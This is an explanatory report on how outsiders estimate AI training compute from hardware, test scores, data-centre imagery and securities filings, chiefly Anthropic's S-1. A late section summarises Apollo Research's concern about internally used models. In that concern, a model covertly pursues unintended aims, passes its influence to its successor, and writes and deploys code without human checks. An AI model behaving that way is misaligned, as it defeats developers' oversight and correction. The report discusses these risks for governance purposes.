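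For 23 models, developers had disclosed enough for researchers to estimate training compute with both methods. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. That is good agreement, but it covers only models whose developers were willing to publish the inputs.

### A cluster whose use nobody has disclosed

Suppose the press reports that a company trained its new model for 90 days at a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about the speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit format. If the run had the whole cluster to itself at 40% utilisation, then

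100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

But the company hasn't said how efficiently the chips ran, or how much of the cluster's time went to this model. Experiments, other models and customers' queries may have used the rest. The table gives the total training compute for a range of plausible values of both.

| Share of the cluster's time | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
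|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 100% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |

The estimates range from about 6 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, so an outsider can't tell whether the model crossed California's threshold of 10^26. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of the cluster's time the training run used. At every utilisation in the table, the run stays below the threshold if it used a quarter of the cluster's time and exceeds it if it used half. At 40% utilisation, the run exceeds the threshold if it used more than about 32% of the cluster's time.

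The same ignorance doesn't matter for the EU's threshold of 10^25, because even the lowest figure in the table is nearly six times higher. Rough estimates are good enough unless a model is close to a threshold, in which case they are nearly useless.

### From test scores, budgets and prices

When the hardware is also secret, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Epoch AI collects scores on many tests for models with known compute, and for each test fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. To check the estimate, it leaves out some of the test scores and sees whether the result stays about the same.

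Suppose that on some test, ten times the compute raises the typical score from 50 to 70. A closed model that scores 60 would seem to have used about three times as much compute as one that scores 50. But if its developer had found better training methods worth 10 points, the two models would have used the same amount, and the estimate would be about three times too high. Epoch AI reduces this error by comparing models of similar algorithmic efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only reference models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so.

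The method also fails on easy tests, where scores are near the top of an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat there, so the difference between 97% and 98% could correspond to a small difference in compute or an enormous one.

Outsiders can estimate chip-hours from a leaked budget. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, $500 million buys roughly 170 to 250 million hours. Chips like those in the worked case, running at 40% utilisation, would perform 2.4 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. It is hard to find out what the budget covered, because the spending totals in company accounts combine training with everything else.

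The price of using a model is a weaker clue. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output. He thinks the prices probably reflect the model's size. But they also include an unknown profit margin, and model size is only one of the two numbers needed to calculate 6ND.

### Epoch's error ranges

Epoch AI gives each record in its database a confidence grade. Each grade is a 90% interval, meaning the true value should fall inside it nine times out of ten.

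| Grade | Error in either direction | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | Figures the developer reported, or a calculation with only utilisation left to guess |
| Likely | factor of 10 | Several ambiguous details, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time |

GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI withheld, has the lowest grade. Erben and colleagues repeat a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100s, and they estimate that a modern frontier run lasts two to four months. At a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s per GPU and 30–50% utilisation, these figures imply a total of 1.2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate looks precise enough to place GPT-4 above the EU's threshold.

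The estimate is only as reliable as the report about the chips, though. Applying the Speculative range to the middle of the estimate gives a range from about 7 × 10^23, little more than twice GPT-3's total, to about 7 × 10^26, seven times California's threshold. That may be too wide for GPT-4, since several of the reported details are consistent with each other, but estimates for closed models in general can be this uncertain.

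Developers can estimate their own training compute much more accurately than outsiders can. The European Commission expects their estimates to be within 30% of the actual figure, and allows that much error mainly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends.

### Training methods that upset the arithmetic

For years, outsiders could estimate a model's training compute from pre-training alone, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article written jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Four practices have since made training compute harder to estimate.

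After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which they have a model attempt large numbers of problems, grade the attempts, and adjust the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, but the formula 6ND leaves this out because D covers only the tokens the model trains on. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes 6N. For each token of answer length, the total is about 100 × 2N + 10 × 6N = 260N operations, but the formula gives 60N.

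Reinforcement learning, the part missing from outside estimates, used to take little compute. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning would soon use more compute than pre-training, though developers cannot sustain such growth for long.

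Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores by fitting a curve to older models. If a new training method produces large gains from little compute, the estimate for a model trained that way will be far too high.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this text took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the text. An estimate based on phi-4's parameters and training tokens would miss that compute. An estimate based on the chips that trained phi-4 would also miss it if GPT-4o ran on different chips. Epoch AI excludes synthetic data generation from its totals.

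In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating the detailed outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta also trained the smaller Llama 4 models this way. The usual formulas work well enough for the student, but an estimate from test scores will be too high, because the student performs like a model trained with much more compute.

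Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports, based on press accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. An outsider who divided the capacity of OpenAI's chips among the models it released that year would therefore have greatly overestimated the compute used in their final training runs. Estimating from parameter and token counts avoids this error because it covers only the released model.

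### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) is the clearest recent example of outside inference. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. On this trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year.

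Most earlier models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for later training, so developers could increase later training several times over at little cost. Epoch AI estimates that new reinforcement learning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could match the result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training.

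OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't have enough time, problems to train on or spare compute for the necessary experiments, while competitors were pressing and Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside, and OpenAI could have had other reasons, such as wanting a model that was cheap to run.

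The analysis only ranks the two models by training compute. It gives no FLOP figure for either and describes the exact numbers as uncertain. Outsiders can often rank two models from the same company more confidently than they can estimate the compute used for either one, because some errors, such as a wrong guess about the company's usual efficiency, affect both estimates in the same direction.

The ranking also depends on what "training compute" includes. Epoch AI ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but it counted only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected, according to press reports, to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

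For the closed models of 2026, the analysis includes a forecast but no estimates. The forecast was that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good text or training problems might prevent this. Under the group's grading rules, a closed model would normally rank as Speculative if its developer keeps its size, data and hardware secret.

### Data centres from above

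Even if a company doesn't publish its training FLOP total, it can't easily hide a data center that uses as much electricity as a small city. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks the largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers find the sites through news and satellite images, then add permits and company statements to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

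The images show cooling equipment, which sits on roofs or around the edges of the buildings because AI chips produce so much heat. The researchers count and measure the units and fans to estimate how much heat they could remove, and from that, roughly how much power the site can use. TechSpot reports that this estimate can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed.

Turning power into chips takes another assumption. Epoch AI uses the following formula to estimate the power behind a training run:

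power = facility overhead × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server raises that by a factor of about 1.82, and cooling and other losses raise it by a further factor of about 1.08. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs roughly 138 megawatts. An observer can reverse the calculation to estimate that a 138-megawatt site can power about 100,000 H100s, or a different number of newer chips.

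Chip sales help outsiders choose what chip efficiency to assume when estimating a data center's capacity. *Largest AI Data Center* explains that most of the capacity estimates assume the efficiency of the most-sold chips, which differ from company to company. Google, for example, mostly runs chips of its own design. At a few sites, including Colossus 1 and 2, the owner has disclosed the type and number of chips, which makes those estimates much more reliable. Sales figures also put an upper limit on estimates of the industry's total capacity, but they don't show which training run used a particular chip.

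In November 2025 the database covered only an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. It has grown since, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists an update on 23 November 2026 and a report, published earlier that month, on a Huawei site at Horinger in China. Outsiders can check only part of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its rival model to companies instead of publishing it.

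Such a database can help rule out that a developer crossed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a given time. Reaching it in four months on H100s at 50% utilisation would take about 19,000 chips, or some 27 megawatts. A company with access to far less than that could not have done it in four months. Regulators could use this to clear most small developers without asking them anything.

A data centre's capacity doesn't show whether a large training run took place there. According to Epoch AI, the companies may use these sites to experiment on, train and deploy models, and a building looks much the same from space in each case. Over a year at 50% utilisation, the 100,000-chip cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for fifteen training runs at California's threshold, but it may not have been used for any. Power consumption over time would show how heavily the chips were used,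 but not what they were used for.

A training run can span several sites, so the capacity of one site isn't an upper limit on the compute used. Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no one cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company trained it across several. To estimate the upper limit, an observer needs to count every site a company owns or rents, including space in cloud providers' buildings shared with other customers.

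### What ought to count

Researchers with complete access to a developer's records could still disagree about its training compute, because there is no agreed definition of which operations to count. Developers have an interest in a narrower definition, since it would keep more models below the thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, published an early set of rules for counting training compute. Its *Issue Brief* recommends counting every operation equally, whatever the number format. It excludes discarded versions of a model and recomputation, where a chip repeats a calculation to avoid storing the result. It accepts approximations if together they change the total by less than 5%.

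Excluding recomputation is easy to defend, because the repeated work saves memory and adds nothing to the model. Excluding discarded versions is harder to defend, because the developer uses failed runs to choose the settings of the run that succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information from discarded versions does not go explicitly into the final model. Erben and colleagues, who are not industry representatives, agree, and regard failed branches as contributing more to progress in the field than to any one model. But if the count is meant to measure how much effort went into a capability, leaving out the experiments omits what may be the largest part of that effort.

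One practical reason to leave experiments out of an estimate of a model's training compute is that a single experiment may inform several later models, and there is no obvious rule for dividing its compute among them. The European Commission also excludes experiments because, in its view, they improve a model only through what people learn from them.

The Frontier Model Forum has no rule for synthetic data or distillation, and here the other proposals diverge.

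| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Leave out in principle | Count, unless the data is public |
| Training a distillation teacher | No rule | Leave out if the teacher is fixed | Leave out |
| Acceptable inaccuracy | Approximations under 5% | Minor techniques under 20% in total | 30% overall |

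Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, because developers can reuse the data for other models, as they can with human-written text, and because auditors can't easily tell which model generated it. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The European Commission follows the Act and includes even the compute for text the developer discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

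Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposed counting only pre-training compute. They argued that research linking compute to performance had measured pre-training, and that later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most 14% in the large models they had seen. They also noted that developers retrain the same base model many times, so a full count would need constant revision. This last argument still has force, but the figures are out of date because R1-Zero's later training added a fifth.

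These choices can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. For example, a model might use 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, another 20% of that amount for reinforcement learning, as in R1-Zero, and another 25% for synthetic data, bringing the total to about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the total includes | FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| With reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
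| With synthetic data as well | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Combining models creates a similar dispute. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that combining models creates new abilities in proportion to the compute used. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, though they know of no case. The European Commission's guidelines say the developer should add up the compute behind all the combined weights, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

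A company could use distillation to avoid a compute threshold by training a teacher model far above it, keeping that model for internal use, and selling a student model that falls below it. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student's total would close this loophole, but even a tiny student that had learned very little would then get the same large total. Epoch AI concludes that nobody yet understands how much each kind of compute adds to a model's abilities, and suggests using totals only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

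In Europe, the Commission's rules matter most for now. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers must document their method and assumptions, so officials can ask what a compute total includes. But an outsider comparing one company's leaked figure with another's published figure usually can't find out whether the two cover the same work.

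## What securities filings reveal about spending on compute

Accounts alone can't show whether a model crossed a legal compute threshold, because they report compute in dollars and the thresholds are set in operations. But they do cover all of a company's spending on compute, and shareholders can sue if a prospectus contains false figures. Anthropic became the first stand-alone American frontier developer to publish full accounts when it filed its S-1 in October 2026.

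### Why private companies owe the public no accounts

Under American law, a company's duty to publish its accounts depends on how many people own its shares. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once it has $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors, a category for institutions and wealthy individuals. Moini explains in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that Congress set these limits in 2012 to let growing companies stay private for longer, and left most employee shares out of the count.

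A developer can therefore raise tens of billions of dollars from a few hundred funds without reaching either limit. Anthropic (2026) reported that it was valued at $965 billion after a funding round in May, when it was still not required to publish its accounts.

A company that sells shares to the public must report on its business and finances. Its S-1, filed before the sale, must contain audited annual accounts, the main risks, executives' pay and management's explanation of the results. After the sale, it files an audited report every year (a 10-K), an unaudited one after each of the other three quarters (a 10-Q), and short notices of important events in between. Anthropic's first 10-K will be due around the end of March 2027.

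### Blanks and redactions

The SEC lets a company submit its S-1 as a confidential draft and publish it as little as 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft, and the public version followed on 26 October, almost five months after SEC staff had the document. Journalists obtained a copy of the draft, and in September Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reported from it that Anthropic had spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024.

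The first public version can still omit the price and the number of shares, and companies often leave other figures blank and fill them in by amendment. SEC rules treat interim accounts as out of date after about 135 days, so a company that wants to sell shares in mid-November can't rely on accounts that end in June.

Redacted contract terms stay hidden much longer than details left blank in a filing. A company must attach its most important contracts to the S-1, but may remove terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential. It doesn't need permission beforehand, though SEC staff can ask for the full text. Companies often redact unit prices, and the price of a chip-hour is the figure outsiders most need to convert spending into FLOP.

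Readers sometimes confuse blanks in a filing with redactions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* described the total for Anthropic's spending commitments as redacted, but Anthropic had left it blank and filled it in a week later.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. It spent $2.38 billion of that on running Claude for paying customers. Anthropic did not break down the remainder by purpose, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated R&D spending by subtracting the most that free access to Claude could have cost from the remainder.

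| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

If free access had cost nothing, the last figure for 2026 would be $6.57 billion. If Tom's Hardware sorted the cost categories correctly, the true amount is between $5.93 billion and $6.57 billion, a spread of about 11%. By comparison, Epoch AI's error ranges for the compute of single models are at least a factor of 3.

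But this much firmer number combines training, research and the staff's own use of Claude, and an outsider can't separate them. Anthropic states that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it doesn't disclose how it divides the resource. The S-1 also doesn't give the share of each type of chip or the capacity in gigawatts. When it announced its deal with Amazon, Anthropic had put the new capacity at up to 5 gigawatts.

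The amount Anthropic spends on compute for customers is also partly its own choice. The company says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so a bigger training programme would have left less for them.

### Commitments to suppliers

The S-1 is more detailed about what Anthropic has promised to buy. Tom's Hardware compiled the deals and the conditions for leaving them.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
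|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Google and others (further Google-designed chips) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
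| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only on breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

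Adding the minimums, maximums and estimates gives $782–807 billion, a total that mixes firm commitments with options. Other published totals count different items. Reuters found $518 billion in the confidential draft, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses a figure from the first public version. Anthropic's own total was among the figures left blank.

### What the later filings filled in

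Anthropic filed its first amendment on 2 November. The amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and raised the commitment to Google to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The named deals had added up to 10 to 13% less than this total, partly because Anthropic signed some deals later or had not described them.

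AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note on an investment firm's website, reports that about $213.8 billion of the total commitments depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate.

The amendment also added third-quarter figures. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.81 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than for the first two quarters combined. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares this with $433 million in all of 2023.

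Spending must have grown faster than the amount of computing, because part of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. That $5 billion was about half of the quarter's compute bill.

CNN Chile also reports when the commitments fall due, with $69.8 billion owed in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion in total before the end of 2030. At the third quarter's rate, a year of compute costs about $39 billion. The payments due in a period don't exactly match the costs recorded for it, but the payment schedule is a better guide to Anthropic's plans than satellite images are.

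The price range, the number of shares and the current pace of revenue stayed blank in the filing. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share on 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective. Coverage at that point showed little change in the commitments. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports commitments of more than $70 billion due within twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030. None of the coverage of these filings gives a separate figure for training, or a count of chips or FLOP.

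### From dollars to FLOP

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Anthropic paid $2 for each chip-hour, that each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 40%. The $5.93 billion would then have bought

$5.93 billion ÷ $2 ≈ 2.97 billion chip-hours

(2.97 × 10^9) × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is enough for about forty training runs at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If most of the money went on experiments, smaller models and internal use, the largest single run might have taken 5% of the compute, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twice the threshold. If Anthropic had concentrated on one flagship model, that run might have taken 50%, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is twenty times the threshold.

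At $4 per chip-hour, every figure halves, and the small run is almost exactly at the threshold. Newer chips cost more per hour but also perform more operations, so the price per operation matters more than the price per chip-hour, and Anthropic publishes neither. Anthropic also records the cost of most capacity as suppliers make it available, so the recorded cost includes idle chips.

Timing also makes it hard to work out the cost of a training run from the accounts, because a run can start in one accounting period and finish in the next. If a run fell entirely within the half-year, Anthropic can't have spent more on it than $6.57 billion, the upper figure for training, research and internal use. That limit still leaves a range about as wide as the ones researchers get from reports about clusters.

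Estimating compute from reported spending will probably get harder. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that much of the committed money is for Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure. A company that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years of accounts, so a year's expense is a weaker guide to how much computing it did that year.

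### SpaceX's disclosure of the Anthropic contract

The public learned the terms of one of Anthropic's largest contracts from a competitor's securities filing. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to its S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II data centres, with a lower fee in the first two months. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

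That made Anthropic's bill from one supplier about $15 billion a year, twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written while Anthropic's draft was still confidential, called the deal the company's largest known contract. SpaceX could hardly have left a customer that large out of its filing, since its investors would want to know how much of its income a rival could cancel at three months' notice.

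The physical details come from a separate source, IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), which describes the capacity at Colossus 1 as more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. Dividing the monthly fee by the number of chips and the 730 hours in a month gives $7.80 per chip-hour, nearly four times the price assumed in the illustration. But the fee also covers capacity at Colossus II, which IDC's count leaves out, so the real price was lower by an unknown amount.

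The SpaceX figure also went out of date quickly. By October, Anthropic had disclosed in its own filing that the contract would rise to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which it expected in December.

Lenders and chip makers are another source of information about spending on compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion. Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its S-1.

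### Investors that also sell compute and resell Claude

Some of the companies that supply Anthropic with compute also own part of it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may invest up to $15 billion more, while Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion. Both further investments are subject to conditions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, where they bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

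Anthropic's share sale strengthened its ties to other technology companies. advertising.gr's *Ιστορική IPO για την Anthropic* reports that Google, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD were among the buyers in a $26 billion private placement alongside the public offering.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its relationships with cloud companies could create conflicts of interest, and that these companies, which also compete with it, can see its prices and commercial terms. Amazon can see how much compute it sells to Anthropic, what Claude earns on Amazon's marketplace, and what investors have learned about Anthropic's budget.

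When a compute supplier also owns shares in its customer, critics call the arrangement circular, because the supplier's investment can come back to it as payment for compute. The two sides may accept a high price for compute in return for better terms on the investment, or the reverse, which makes it harder for outsiders to trust a conversion from dollars to FLOP. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's prices are distorted in this way, but a reader can't rule it out from the accounts.

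### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has filed confidentially but postponed its listing until at least 2027. Business Today reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns for the delay. For now, outsiders rely on leaked budgets and press reports, including the research spending figures used in the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5. From such material, You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, while Anthropic's has been quadrupling. The leaks separate research from other computing more clearly than Anthropic's S-1 does, but no auditor has checked them and OpenAI doesn't answer to shareholders for their accuracy.

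Google and Meta have published accounts for years, but these reveal less about AI than Anthropic's do. Listed companies report results by business segment. Google's parent, Alphabet, groups the cost of developing its general AI models with corporate expenses. Meta reports one segment for its apps and another for virtual reality, with none for AI models. Both companies spend heavily on data centres that also run search, advertising and video. SpaceX's accounts also combine model development with other activities, since its AI business both trains Grok and rents chips to Anthropic.

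Moini proposes that the duty to register should depend on a company's valuation, revenue or number of employees as well as its shareholders. OpenAI would then have to publish accounts even if it sold no shares. The change would not affect Google or Meta, which already meet every requirement.

### Whether investor disclosure helps with safety

Securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and Moini says it is the wrong tool for regulating AI safety. Anthropic's S-1 gives some support to that view. A company selling shares wants to look like a normal business, and Mowshowitz complains in his newsletter, thezvi, that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI systems as a fairly ordinary problem.

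Still, some of what investors need to know is relevant to safety. The November amendment added a warning that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", at which point its safety policy applies further rules. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) highlights the disclosure that customers who broke Anthropic's policies accounted for an estimated 5–7% of its revenue between January and September, until it cut them off in August. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Companies rarely volunteer facts like these, and Anthropic had a legal reason to report them accurately.

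The law also requires less disclosure than safety regulators would want, because it does not cover sums too small to affect investors. On the assumptions in the illustration, a training run at California's threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026, and a run at the EU's threshold would cost a tenth as much. A company could therefore train a model that triggers legal duties in both California and the EU without spending enough to have to disclose it in its securities filings.

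## AI systems used inside companies and built into other organisations

A company's accounts show roughly what it spends on computing, but not what it does with a model after training. Its own staff are usually the first users, and they may work with the model for months before customers can buy it. Most legal duties and public tests begin only when the model goes on sale.

### From checkpoint to release

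During training, a developer regularly saves working copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can try out. If a checkpoint is good enough, the company gives it to more teams and uses it in agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. Safety training and testing may still be going on, so the version customers eventually get can differ from the one staff have been using.

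| Stage | What happens in the company | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips run and staff save checkpoints | Data centres, and total spending some months later |
| First internal use | Small teams try checkpoints, sometimes without the final safeguards | Normally nothing |
| Wide internal use | The model writes code and runs experiments, including for its successor | Leaks, and whatever the company chooses to publish |
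| Release | Customers get access, usually with a system card | The model's behaviour, test scores and price |

There is little evidence on how long the middle stages last. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release and Voice Engine, a speech model, for more than a year. It also cites an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

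METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Model 2 had been finished for three to four months and the public still could not use it.

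State law imposes a few duties to report on internal use. Otherwise, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies have to disclose little while they develop and use a model themselves, and most duties apply when they release it. The paper also points to the loss of public pressure, since an internal model has no customers to object. When customers discover a problem with a product, the company often fixes it, as Anthropic did with the hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5.

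### Apollo Research's case for governing internal use

Stix and colleagues wrote their report for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They argue that because researchers are an AI developer's scarcest and most expensive workers, a model that could do their work might be worth more inside the company than on the market, particularly if it helped to build a better model. Selling it would also let rivals use it. The leading developer might therefore release less and less, and never release some models at all.

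Stix and colleagues argue that an internal model could be more dangerous than the public version. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with everything. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives staff a reason to weaken them. An internal model might also be able to read the company's research, write code for its successor and put that code into use without a person checking it.

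They worry about two outcomes in particular. In one, a model that covertly pursues aims its developers never intended helps to build the next model and passes its influence on. In the other, a company uses its models to gain so much economic or political power that democratic institutions can't respond in time. They make five recommendations:

- Developers should extend their safety policies to internal use and test for covert behaviour before staff get a model.
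- They should set rules on who may use the most advanced models, and for what.
- A dedicated board and a separate team should supervise these decisions.
- Developers should give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a system card before internal use begins.
- Companies and governments should prepare joint emergency plans.

The fourth recommendation would not make anything public, so most commercial objections to disclosure don't apply to it. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy or better security in return. They also reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and Europe and found that "deploy" in most of them could cover more than public or commercial release. Some regulators may therefore already have authority over internal use, if courts accept that reading.

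The report's weak point is its evidence. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about what companies do internally, and much of their comparison between internal and public models is speculation. One problem they predicted has since appeared: according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it. Their prediction that developers would stop selling their best models has been less accurate. Anthropic needs customer income to pay for compute, so it has a strong reason to keep releasing models.

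### Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concedes that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Only evidence from inside the companies can do that, and the companies decide what to publish.

In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. Its main figure, the share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to Scripps News, Anthropic defines Claude as leading a task if it can turn a high-level prompt into a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves the work instead of guiding each step. Claude had some part in 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time. Anthropic also said that 6–12% of its computing goes to safety monitoring, depending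 on the task. Public figures on how a frontier developer divides its compute are rare.

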